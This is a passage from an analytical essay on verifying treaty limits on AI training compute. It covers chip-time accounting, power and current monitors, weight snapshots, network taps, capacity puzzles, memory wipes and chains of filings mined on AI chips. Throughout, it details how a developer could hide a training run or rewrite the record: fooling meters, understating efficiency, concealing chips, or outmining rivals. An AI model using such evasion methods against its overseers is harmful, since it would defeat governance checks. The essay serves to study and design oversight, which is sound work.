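Unrecorded payments are not a problem for Bitcoin, because a payment that never reaches the chain moves no coins there, and the person expecting the money will complain. But an unrecorded training run still produces a model that the developer can use or sell, and nobody outside the developer is waiting for the run to appear in the record. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to examine the developer's chips rather than its filings.

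### Accounting for the chips' time

In compute accounting, the verifier calculates how much work A's known chips could have done, subtracts the work A declared, and treats the remainder as the most A could have hidden on those chips. The table shows an invented example in which A has 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or nine million chip-days.

| Use of A's chips | Chip-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
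| First declared run | 3,600,000 | 40.0% |
| Second declared run | 1,500,000 | 16.7% |
| Serving customers and small experiments | 3,150,000 | 35.0% |
| Repairs and idle time | 300,000 | 3.3% |
| Unexplained | 450,000 | 5.0% |

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the unexplained chip-days amount to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a run above the European threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a run of that size, the verifier would have to explain about 97 per cent of the chips' time. If 5 per cent of A's capacity went unexplained for a year, it would amount to 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

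A can also hide time inside the work it declares. Even if an audit confirms that the first run performed the stated operations, the run may not have needed all of its chip-days. If it achieved 45 per cent of the chips' peak speed and A reported 36 per cent, it needed only 2.88 million chip-days. A could use the other 720,000 for a secret run, and they would not show up in the remainder. One remedy would be to predict how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among the field's unsolved problems.

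Power meters can provide a separate estimate of total computation. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10 per cent error when inferring an H100's computation from its power use. Random errors would largely cancel out over 100,000 chips. But if A found a way to make every meter read 10 per cent low, it could hide 900,000 chip-days, enough for a training run about four-fifths the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

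Electrical measurements can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU. A monitor given examples only of permitted work, which was idling and answering users' queries, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds.

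This method suits chips that should do no training at all. On A's training cluster, a monitor would have to distinguish a secret run from a declared one, which is harder. The result also depends on an honest initial recording. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single alarm is a weak basis for an estimate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising alarms at the same time.

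### Known and hidden data centres

All of this applies only to chips the verifier knows about. If A keeps another 5,000 in an unmarked warehouse, it can account for every hour at its declared sites and still carry out the third run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates the goal of accounting for the use of known AI data centres from that of establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

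The paper identifies six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors such as power meters. These are most directly useful for checking known data centres, because inspectors have to find a building before they can install a meter there. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, which can help both to check known data centres and to find secret ones. A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Satellite images and public information can supplement them.

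A small site would be hard to spot from outside, because 5,000 H100s with cooling draw roughly seven megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, reports that intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15 per cent. Clymer expects chips to be easier to count, but still doubts outsiders could tell whether a country had moved 5 per cent of its computing power to secret sites.

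### Snapshots and a register of chips

Shavit's 2023 design uses weight snapshots to check known chips and a register to reveal missing ones. Each snapshot is a hash of the part of the model in one chip's memory. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, takes snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a training transcript that explains every snapshot they find.

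Undeclared runs can be detected by requiring every weight hash stored on a chip to match a declared transcript. If a developer leaves out a run, the chips that carried it out still hold hashes of the run's weights, and no declared transcript accounts for them. The developer would have to invent one that does, so the problem again becomes checking a false claim.

The inspectors need to find only one such chip. Let x be the fraction of A's chips that took part in the hidden run, and w the chance that a participating chip holds a snapshot from it. If the inspectors examine n chips, they miss the run with probability

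(1 − xw)ⁿ.

A run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would require about 3,800 H100s at full speed, or 3.8 per cent of A's chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the participating chips will take at least one during the run. Inspecting 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year, gives a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps A, because the inspectors return every month.

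A snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that A exceeded the limit, since A could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore counts only snapshots taken after the run passes the limit, and guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit. To catch runs just above 10²⁵ operations with equal certainty, inspectors would need to examine about twice as many chips. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this work, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

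Monitors can sample only the chips they know about, so Shavit proposed an international register to track each chip from the factory to its current owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips, so monitors could count what left each one. If chips disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Random inspections would also test the register, because an owner who had secretly resold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

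The register of AI chips would be incomplete from the start, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them by 2023, many without the required security features and some in places that governments could not trace. The system could reliably detect only training runs that need more computing power than the untracked chips have combined. Firmware also cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips at first. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the party being checked allowed the verifier to monitor.

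### Recording everything that crosses the cable

Shavit's design requires rival states to trust the security features of each other's chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), considers such trust unrealistic and puts the monitoring equipment outside the chips. Network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside world. They hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. A keeps the traffic itself and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

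The verifier later picks hashes at random, and A fails the audit if it cannot supply the traffic they were computed from. The traffic goes into a sealed room in A's data centre, where at least three separate sets of computers repeat the work. A trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The computers release a verdict only if all the sets agree, and A's secrets stay in the building.

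An audit of a declared run samples only what A chose to file. Here the sample comes from all the traffic that passed through the cable, so A cannot keep the third run out of it by failing to declare that run. If A entered the taps' hashes in its registered log, it also could not later drop traffic that might expose the run. Cankaya calculates that if one in a thousand items is false, 3,000 random checks will find at least one false item with 95 per cent probability. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre.

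But one item in a thousand does not amount to a thousandth of the computing, because a training run can go on for weeks inside a group of servers while sending almost nothing out. To see the run directly, the verifier would need taps on the much faster links between the servers, or taps around the boundary of the whole training cluster.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, accepts this limitation. Its device sits at the boundary between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and removes timing patterns and spare fields that could carry hidden messages. Glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment is doing. The device is meant to stop A from exporting the results of a secret run, but it does not prevent the run itself.

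Some data would still leak, mainly because checkers cannot yet reproduce every model output exactly, which leaves room to hide data in ordinary answers. The design also assumes that guards and sensors have closed every other route out of the building, including radio and power lines. Nobody has built the device yet, but according to the paper, a small team of engineers could probably make a demonstration version in a few months.

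A could blame a mismatch on faulty hardware, as in the replay of a declared run. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

### Puzzles that measure capacity

Proof of work can also help with accounting by measuring computing power. Bitcoin's software already infers the miners' total hash power from the pace of recent blocks. A verifier could likewise send puzzles to A's data centre and infer from the answers how many chips were there and free to work.

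Bitcoin's own puzzle would be useless for this, because A could answer with a single mining machine and leave its whole cluster free for a secret run. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, chose tasks that favour GPUs over other hardware. They tested four:

- a hash puzzle that needs a lot of memory;
- a puzzle based on multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI training;
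- many parallel chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before;
- a test of whether a block of data is still in the chip's own memory.

In each round, the verifier sends a fresh random challenge, checks the answer and records how long it took. Solving times for the hash and matrix puzzles vary widely by chance, so the verifier has to average them. The average of n times has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, so the verifier needs about 1,600 answers to detect a 5 per cent loss of speed at two standard errors. The chains of calculations take a much more consistent time, so they need fewer rounds.

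Running other work on the chip slowed its answers. On the T4, an older Nvidia chip, a language model using nine gigabytes of memory delayed the hash puzzle more than one using two. On an H100, larger models delayed the matrix puzzle more.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asked at random moments for a hash that depended on the data and a new random number. If the data had moved to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter language model did not fit beside the data and pushed part of it out, which caused a visible delay.

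These measurements are promising but not yet a reliable test. The paper gives no rates for false alarms or missed detections, and it presents the results as indicators rather than proof. The method can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip, so an identical chip elsewhere could answer in place of the one under test.

A quick answer shows that the chip had enough free capacity during the test, but not what it was doing a minute earlier. A could pause a secret run, answer, and resume, unless the test left too little time to clear the chip. If a chip spends 5 per cent of its time on hidden work that A cannot clear quickly enough, 60 tests at random moments have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A late answer is ambiguous because declared work also causes delays, so the verifier has to know how much delay to expect from that work or ask A to stop it.

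The verifier also can't use puzzles to find chips in a hidden warehouse. If the party being verified could connect those chips to the declared site, it might even use them to answer the puzzles while the declared chips continued secret work. The verifier would need to tap the site's cables to rule this out.

A more demanding approach would be to run puzzles continuously on any capacity the declared work leaves free. Declared work and puzzles together should account for nearly all of the chips' capacity, and A could hide only as much computation as the verifier's margin of error. Clymer suggests that proof of work or proof of memory should account for more than 95 per cent of computation. In the example above, the remaining 5 per cent would still be enough for a run over the European threshold.

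Running puzzles constantly also takes resources from a chip's other work. The three computing tasks used extra power and memory and slowed a language model running on the same chip. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, because it ran only briefly at random intervals of up to two minutes. But its 60 gigabytes would fill three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, and a large model might need that space.

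### Filling the memory

A verifier could go further and fill the chip's memory completely, leaving no room for a secret model. *Notes on software-based compute-usage verification*, a December 2025 research note, credits Luke Marks and Daniel Reuter with this "memory exhaustion" idea and warns that its own analysis probably contains major errors. The verifier makes the chip store random data that A cannot compress, then repeatedly requests parts of it at short notice. Training needs a lot of memory for weights and intermediate results, so a large run could not continue while the chip held this data.

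If A's chips are meant to be idle, switching them off and reading the power meter would be simpler than filling their memory. Memory filling is more useful as an occasional wipe between periods of normal work. A wipe erases a secret run's progress unless A has saved a copy elsewhere. To continue the run, A must bring the weights back over a cable, where a network tap records a hash that A will have to explain. Taps alone miss computing that stays inside the cluster, but regular wipes limit how long a secret run can stay there.

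Amodo's *Memory Wipes* (2026) describes early experiments in which the verifier sends a short seed and the machine uses it to generate random data. The machine calculates a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The verifier could send all the data itself, but filling the 500 terabytes of memory and storage in a full rack of servers would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

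The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. The processor in the tests could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time. The engineers arranged the series so that recalculating a deleted value would take at least 65,536 hashes. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the value. The data must fill all the machine's memory and disks at once, or A could move its secret weights from one disk to another during the wipe.

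From these tests, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage included, it could take more than 24 hours, because the drives slow down sharply once their fast cache is full. A small part of the memory must always hold the software that carries out the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce that part to less than a gigabyte.

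A daily wipe that skipped the disks would take about 3 per cent of A's computing time, plus the time needed to reload its work. On a $100 million run, that 3 per cent is worth roughly $3 million. A weekly wipe would take only 0.4 per cent without the disks, but about 14 per cent with them. Using servers without disks would avoid most of this lost time, provided that A kept its checkpoints on the far side of the network tap.

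Wiping one server at a time would not be enough, because A could move a secret model to a neighbouring server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over the network can show whether an answer came from a server's own memory or a neighbour's. Until someone demonstrates this, the verifier would have to disconnect each server during the test or wipe the whole group at the same time.

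## When the miners hold the compute being governed

The puzzles that measure a data centre's capacity could also build a chain. If the five developers must keep some chips busy with proof of work anyway, each solution could cover the latest filings and, as in Bitcoin, the hash of the previous block. The developers would then have their own record and no longer depend on Bitcoin's price, fees or mining pools. Bitcoin's puzzle doesn't suit AI chips, so they would need a different one, such as a puzzle built on large matrix multiplications.

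A chain mined with AI chips loses the main advantage of anchoring in Bitcoin, where the companies under inspection have almost none of the mining power. The developers with the most compute, who have the most to declare, also have the most control over the chain that records their declarations.

### Two developers are enough

Suppose all five developers mine with the same fraction of their chips, so their shares of hash power match their shares of compute: 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent. No developer has a majority alone. A can form one with B (60 per cent) or with C (55 per cent). A majority without A requires both B and C, along with D or E.

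A and B could keep new filings off the chain from the first day by refusing to build on any block that contains them. Replacing an old entry would take them five times its age, so a week-old notice would take five weeks and a year-old notice five years. A and C would need ten times the entry's age, and A, B and C together would need about 1.7 times.

Ownership of real AI chips is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, equivalent to some five million H100s. All five are American. If they did the mining, the US government could control a majority of the mining power by giving orders to a few of them, and a rival state would have little reason to trust the chain.

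Developers may not control the chips they mine with. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. If D rented its chips from B, B could cut D off and mine with the chips itself. That would raise B's share from 25 to 37 per cent, giving B and C a majority without A.

### Chips that are not mining

Developers buy AI chips to train and run models, and a chip that is mining does neither, so they would want to mine with as few as possible. If each developer mines with 1 per cent of its chips, the chain works normally, but 99 per cent of the compute is outside it. Any developer can start mining with more of its chips without telling anyone.

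C holds 20 per cent of compute. The other four hold 80 per cent and mine with a hundredth of that, which is 0.8 per cent of the total. C can match them with 0.8/20 of its own fleet, so it overtakes them with just over 4 per cent. In general, if the others mine with a fraction m of their chips, a developer with a share s of all compute overtakes them by mining with more than

m(1 − s)/s

of its own. The table applies this with m at 1 per cent. The last column assumes that all five have mined at that level for a year and that one of them then secretly uses its entire fleet to replace the year's entries.

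| Developer | Share of compute | Share of its own chips needed to overtake the others | Time to replace a year of entries with all its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1.9% | 11 days |
| B | 25% | 3.0% | 15 days |
| C | 20% | 4.0% | 19 days |
| D | 12% | 7.3% | 33 days |
| E | 8% | 11.5% | 52 days |

Even the smallest developer could replace a year of records in under two months, and C could remove a day-old notice in 75 minutes. A would not need its declared chips. If its 35 per cent share again amounts to 100,000 H100s, the five developers together mine with fewer than 3,000 chips, while A has 5,000 in its unmarked warehouse.

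Compute accounting would catch the longer attacks. A nineteen-day attack using C's whole fleet would take 21 per cent of its chip time in a 90-day quarter, which C would struggle to explain. An attack of an hour and a quarter would take 0.06 per cent, far less than the share that any method described so far would leave unexplained.

The developers could protect the list of filings better by mining with more chips, but this would take up a large share of their compute. To rule out a surprise attack by one developer, the other four would have to mine all the time with more than 25 per cent of their chips if the attacker were C, or more than 54 per cent if it were A.

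The four companies could instead wait for an attack and respond to it. They hold 80 per cent of compute, so they could easily outmine C if they all switched to mining. However, they would learn of C's branch only when C published it, and by then it would be the longest chain, so their software would adopt it. To restore the old branch, they would have to agree among themselves to override the longest-chain rule. Their decision, rather than the work in each branch, would then settle the dispute.

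Outsiders could also attack. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. If these three companies ran a chain with 1 per cent of their compute, at most 40,000 H100-equivalents would protect it, while others would hold about 12 million.

*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) noted that an attacker could rent enough hash power from cloud-mining services to attack smaller coins, though no such market existed for Bitcoin. AI chips already have a large rental market. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 80,000 chips for a day would cost $3.8 million. If 40,000 chips protect the chain, that would be enough to replace a day-old entry.

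### How growth weakens old entries

Old entries are normally the safest because so much work has been added after them. This protection is much weaker when mining power grows quickly, because miners did most of the early work at a small fraction of the present rate.

Suppose mining power rises smoothly by a factor of 2.5 each year, and call today's rate R. The rate t years ago was then R × 2.5⁻ᵗ. Adding up all the work ever done gives

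R × (1 + 2.5⁻¹ + 2.5⁻² + …)

if the rate changes once a year, and the integral of R × 2.5⁻ᵗ over all past time if it changes continuously. The integral equals R/ln 2.5, or about 1.09R. The entire history of the chain, however long, therefore contains only as much work as the miners would do in 1.1 years at today's rate. With constant mining power, a ten-year-old chain would contain ten years' worth.

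Now let an attacker from outside start a rival chain from the very first block, with twice the honest miners' rate throughout. After x years, the honest miners have added R(2.5ˣ − 1)/ln 2.5 to their chain. The attacker has done twice as much work, but it began with nothing. It draws level when the honest miners' new work equals all their past work:

2.5ˣ − 1 = 1, so x = ln 2/ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years.

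That is about nine months, the time mining power takes to double. The next table shows how long the same attacker would need to remove entries of different ages.

| Age of the entry | Constant mining power | Mining power growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8.0 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 9.0 months |
| 10 years | 120 months | 9.1 months |

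When compute is growing, an entry gains almost no protection after its second year. Growth reduces protection even more when the attackers helped build the chain. If A and B attacked a ten-year-old chain that all five had built at a constant rate, they would need 50 years to rewrite it. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, they would need just under two years.

Bitcoin has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its hash power has also grown. A simple defence is for everyone to save old block headers and run software that refuses any reorganisation deeper than, say, a month. This protects participants who were present at the time, but newcomers have no saved headers and must ask somebody which chain to trust.

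### When a treaty tells miners to switch off

A treaty may require developers to cap their compute use or halt it temporarily. If the limit covers the chips used for mining, developers that comply weaken the chain's security, and a developer that violates the limit gains a larger share of the remaining mining power.

Suppose again that all five mine with the same fraction of their fleets, and that a treaty requires each to switch off half of its chips, miners included. B, C, D and E comply, and their combined mining power falls from 65 to 32.5. If A secretly keeps everything running, it has 35, or 52 per cent of the new total. C could gain a majority the same way if the required cut were more than 75 per cent, and E if it were more than about 91 per cent. In a complete halt, anyone who kept a single rack running would have all the hash power. A record of training runs matters most during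 such a halt, when governments want to know whether anybody is still training.

Even if nobody cheats, a sudden cut in mining power slows the record down. If mining power fell by 80 per cent on a chain that copied Bitcoin's rules, blocks would arrive every 50 minutes instead of every ten. The software might not correct this for 70 days, because it adjusts the mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks. A developer who needed 60 confirmations would wait 50 hours rather than ten.

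The treaty could exempt mining and let the parties use the halted chips only for that. A chip that spends all its time on puzzles cannot train a model, so the same work would protect the record and help to verify the halt. But the electricity would cost about $175 million a year at $50 a megawatt-hour. On the scale used here, the five developers have about 286,000 H100s, which would draw some 400 megawatts with cooling. The chips would also stay powered and connected, so a developer could resume training within hours of leaving the treaty. The exemption would not help if the treaty required the parties to dismantle chips.

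### Chips that keep their value after an attack

Some writers on Bitcoin think its specialised machines are a large part of its protection. Any attacker pays for chip time and electricity during the attack. An attacker that owns machines that can only mine also loses their value if the attack ruins the currency.

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, estimates how much this second loss matters. Bitcoin's miners were earning about $250,000 a block. If an attacker pays only the running costs of an attack lasting a couple of hours, rewards at that level deter attacks worth up to about $5 million. If the attacker also loses all its machines, that limit rises 2,500-fold to about $12.5 billion, his estimate of what the world's Bitcoin mining machines cost.

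Zawy, posting on a Bitcoin research forum in *New paper on Proof of Usable Work*, explains the same idea through the miners' income. The chain has to be the miners' main source of future earnings, so that an attack would cost them more than they gained. If other work paid better, many suitable machines would exist outside the chain, and their owners could occasionally return to cheat it.

AI chips are in this position. If C destroyed all confidence in the developers' chain, its chips would be worth as much as before and could return to training the next day. C would lose only the time the chips spent mining. Suppose C has about 57,000 H100s, each costing $2 an hour, and the others mine with 1 per cent. Replacing a year of records would then cost C $52 million in chip time, and replacing a day-old notice would cost about $140,000. Both are far less than the maximum European fine of $600 million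 in the earlier example.

Pass (2026) counters in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* that miners have more wealth in coins than in machines. He wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, which has an interest in mining on AI chips. Bitcoin miners held about $50 billion in coins and perhaps $20 billion in mining machines, and Pass argues that a crash would wipe out the coins' value even if the chips had other uses. This deterrent requires a valuable coin, however. A treaty record would not need one, and developers would mine because the treaty obliged them to.

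Pass also points out that a manufacturer or a state could secretly stockpile single-purpose mining machines, since idle machines leave little trace. AI chips, by contrast, have customers who notice when the service stops. That is a good argument that an attack lasting weeks would be noticed, but a much weaker one for an attack lasting an hour and a quarter, because C could explain the outage as maintenance. He also accepts that where only some AI chips take part in the chain, an attacker could redirect chips it already has without buying any.

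Pass's main theorem shows that when miners sell the output of their work in a competitive market, acquiring half the hash power for one block costs half the value of the block reward, as in Bitcoin. Selling the output does not make the attack free, because competition has already lowered the price of that output. This answers the common worry that attackers would be "paid to attack". The theorem does not cover what happens to the value of the attacker's chips, which Pass discusses only informally, and it makes the chain's security depend on the size of the block reward.

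### Penalties from outside the chain

Unlike Bitcoin's miners, the five developers are publicly known. They have offices, customers and bank accounts, and their executives can go to prison. A developer caught rewriting the record could lose access to markets and new chips, and no government would believe its next filing. On this view, the courts can punish an attack severely enough that the chain itself does not have to make one ruinous.

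Budish's comparison of Bitcoin with a bank supports this kind of protection. A bank has a few guards, but a robber must also expect the police to arrive and may go to prison. One police force and one set of courts can protect thousands of banks, most of which never need them. Bitcoin, he writes, is like a bank that relies only on a huge number of guards, whom it must pay all the time.

A rough calculation suggests that legal penalties could deter an attack. Suppose C could avoid a $600 million fine by spending $52 million on an attack, for a gain of $548 million. If the penalty for rewriting the record were 10 per cent of a $20 billion turnover, or $2 billion, C would lose money on average if the chance of conviction were above 27 per cent.

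But if the courts are what stops C, the mining adds little. Budish raises the same objection about Bitcoin, whose purpose was to work without the law. Courts are also least useful if C's government ordered the attack, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. C's courts would not punish it, and foreign courts could reach only C's foreign business. Punishment also requires identifying the attacker first.

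### Why the protocol cannot identify the culprit

Budish and colleagues prove that requiring a deposit from each miner and confiscating it after an attack cannot work as a general remedy. They call an attack cheap if the attacker keeps the full value of its resources afterwards, and "expensive due to collapse" if the value of everybody's resources falls, as in a crash. A good protocol would instead make the attacker lose something while honest participants lose nothing.

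Their theorem covers any protocol in which honest participants may go offline without warning, including longest-chain protocols. If an attacker can hold half of the resource that gives participants their influence, no such protocol can both keep accepting new entries and guarantee this kind of targeted punishment. This is true whether the resource is computing power, deposits recorded on the chain or a mixture of the two, even when every message arrives promptly.

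The proof formalizes the earlier argument about two equal groups of miners, one of which hides its blocks. Suppose C, D and E are offline for a week, and A and B mine with equal numbers of chips. B is honest and hears nothing from A, but it has to carry on because A may have switched off its machines, and a protocol that waited for absent members might never accept another entry. Meanwhile, A is secretly mining a chain with an entry that contradicts one of B's. At the end of the week, A releases its blocks and acts as though B's had only just arrived.

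In the reverse case, B does the hiding and A is honest, but the same blocks are in circulation by the end of the week. The protocol can keep only one of the two contradictory entries, so in at least one of the two cases an honest developer loses an entry it had treated as settled. If that happens in the case where A cheats, a rule that takes A's deposit would also take it when A is honest, because the blocks are the same.

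B knows that it published its blocks on time but cannot prove this to anyone who was away. An inspector who opens the record a month later finds two valid branches with the same amount of work. The time stamps do not help, because each miner writes its own. Anchoring does not help either, since A could have anchored the hashes of its hidden blocks in Bitcoin every day. That would prove that the blocks existed, but not that A had sent them to anybody. If A had more than half the hash power, the inspector might see no dispute, because A's branch would be longer and the software would accept it.

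An inspectorate that wants to assign blame must therefore stay online the whole time and keep its own log of when each block arrived, and the other parties must trust that log. This is feasible, but it brings back the trusted witness that Bitcoin was designed to make unnecessary.

The theorem depends on participants being free to go offline. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden rank protocols by how much information they have about who is taking part, from none in Bitcoin's case to a fixed list of members. Budish and colleagues show that a protocol can confiscate an attacker's deposits if every honest member on the list must stay online, messages always arrive within a known time, and the attacker has less than two-thirds of the total. However, their protocol relies on signed votes and deposits held within the system rather than on mining, and no protocol can confiscate a chip from a data centre.

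### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Attacks by miners who come from elsewhere have happened in practice. Monero, a currency designed for privacy, uses a puzzle that suits ordinary computer processors, so its miners can easily move to other work and back. In 2025 the blockchain network Qubic directed its miners to Monero. It sold the coins they earned and used the money to buy back its own token and pay the miners bonuses. That August it announced a "51% takeover" and presented the campaign as a demonstration of selfish mining.

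Monero's blocks do not reveal who mined them, so Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, combined several sources to identify the ones Qubic mined. They used blocks from Monero nodes, instructions that Qubic sent to its miners, records that Monero users had collected, and keys Qubic later disclosed that identified its rewards. They attributed 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed to Qubic, an average share of 23.38 per cent.

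Qubic's share approached or exceeded half in a few hours, but it never reached 51 per cent over a whole day or week. Some of the hourly peaks may have been luck. Monero produces about 30 blocks an hour, and a miner with a steady 28 per cent of the hash power would find at least half of them in about one hour out of a hundred.

The campaign still disrupted Monero. When Qubic was less active, abandoned branches were almost always one block long. During its most active periods, abandoned branches were longer and more frequent, so reorganisations were deeper. This increased the risk for users who relied on an entry after only one or two blocks, even though Qubic usually had well under a third of the hash power.

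These tactics did not increase Qubic's mining rewards. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of probable selfish mining, in which Qubic had about 28.3 per cent of the hash power but only 25.8 per cent of the accepted blocks. Theory predicts a loss at that size, because Qubic was below the one-third threshold and its blocks tended to reach other miners late. It earned more than it would have from honest mining in two of the ten periods. Monero's puzzles became easier after each disruption, which gave Qubic some extra blocks, but over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them it still earned 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

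Poor execution contributed to the loss. At least eleven times, Qubic's miners produced two competing blocks on top of the same parent, which wasted their own work. Monero users also monitored Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks and tried to release them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and holding back the transactions needed to complete the blocks. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the users' efforts had reduced Qubic's rewards.

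Five developers could attribute blocks more easily, since they could require a signature on each. They would still have to distinguish a real majority from an hour of good luck or an exaggerated claim. A's 35 per cent share is also larger than Qubic's average and large enough to make selfish mining profitable.

### Attackers who do not want the coins

A purely commercial miner would have stopped once the losses became clear, but Qubic may have had other reasons to continue. Lee and Kim suggest that the attention it gained from the campaign may have had promotional value in addition to the mining rewards. They found no sign of lasting damage to Monero's price, which was 1 per cent lower on 17 October than on 1 August. Qubic's own token fell 43 per cent over the same period.

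Economists call an attack meant to harm the currency itself a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who planned to contaminate the gold in Fort Knox. An attacker can profit by betting beforehand that the price will fall. Budish reports that in April 2024 about $9 billion of Bitcoin futures were outstanding on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and about $24 billion on cryptocurrency exchanges. This complicates the argument for single-purpose machines, because a crash that punishes one attacker by making its machines worthless may be what another attacker wants.

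On a chain of training-run records, nearly every serious attacker would have a motive unrelated to the chain's coins. A developer might want to remove evidence of a breach, delay a rival's filing past a deadline or replace an embarrassing estimate of its compute. Nakamoto's argument about rewards is therefore weak here. Larger rewards would go mostly to the developers with the most chips, who are also the most dangerous attackers.

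A state that wanted to leave the treaty might not care which entries it changed. It could have its developer replace a month of filings and publish the new branch openly. The other parties would remember the old branch, but each could then dispute any inconvenient entry from that month by citing whichever branch suited it. If the others mined with 1 per cent of their chips, C could do this in about 38 hours, using chip time worth about $4.3 million.

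## Using AI computation as the proof of work

A chain mined on AI chips is weak mainly because developers keep most of their chips for other work. If training itself were the puzzle, all five developers could mine with all their chips, and C could no longer overtake the others with 4 per cent of its own. The computation that secured the record would also seem to show that the training claimed in it had taken place.

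Proof of useful work is proof of work whose computation is also useful for another purpose. Komargodski and Weinstein recall in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor wished for such a puzzle in 1992, when they first proposed proof of work to deter junk email. One team published a scheme in 2017 but then withdrew its claims of usefulness, and in 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, judged useful proof of work "probably not feasible".

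### What a mining puzzle needs

Bitcoin's puzzle has five properties that ordinary training lacks.

| Requirement | Bitcoin's puzzle | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable difficulty | The software moves the target | Nobody knows beforehand how much training a given accuracy will take |
| Cheap checking | One hash | Repeating the training |
| Dependence on the new block | The block's header is the input | The weights come out the same whatever block they accompany |
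| No reuse of old solutions | A nonce fits only one header | Anyone with a copy of the weights can present them again |
| No shortcut for whoever picks the task | Every header is equally hard | A miner can set a task it has already solved |

Running training and hashing side by side does not help. If developer D spends half its computing on each, a rival that skips the training gets twice as many attempts at the puzzle for the same money. The hashing would also prove nothing about D's training.

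Many early designs instead made miners race to train the same model and gave the next block to the fastest or most accurate. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) explain in *SEDULity* why this fails. Bitcoin's lottery gives each miner blocks in proportion to its hash power, but in a race the fastest miner wins nearly all of them. A would be the fastest of the five developers, and the work of the other four would add nothing to the chain's security. B and C together have 45 per cent of compute against A's 35, so they could train faster than A and rewrite the record without a majority. Most of the training would also be redundant, since the five developers would produce five versions of one model.

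### A lottery inside matrix multiplication

Komargodski and Weinstein's scheme avoids these problems by using matrix multiplication, a lower-level operation than training, as the proof of work. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The scheme turns each multiplication into a batch of proof-of-work attempts, each with a small chance of winning. They first published it with Schen in 2025.

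Suppose a miner needs the product of X = [1 2; 3 4] and Y = [5 6; 7 8], where a semicolon starts a new row. The answer is [19 22; 43 50].

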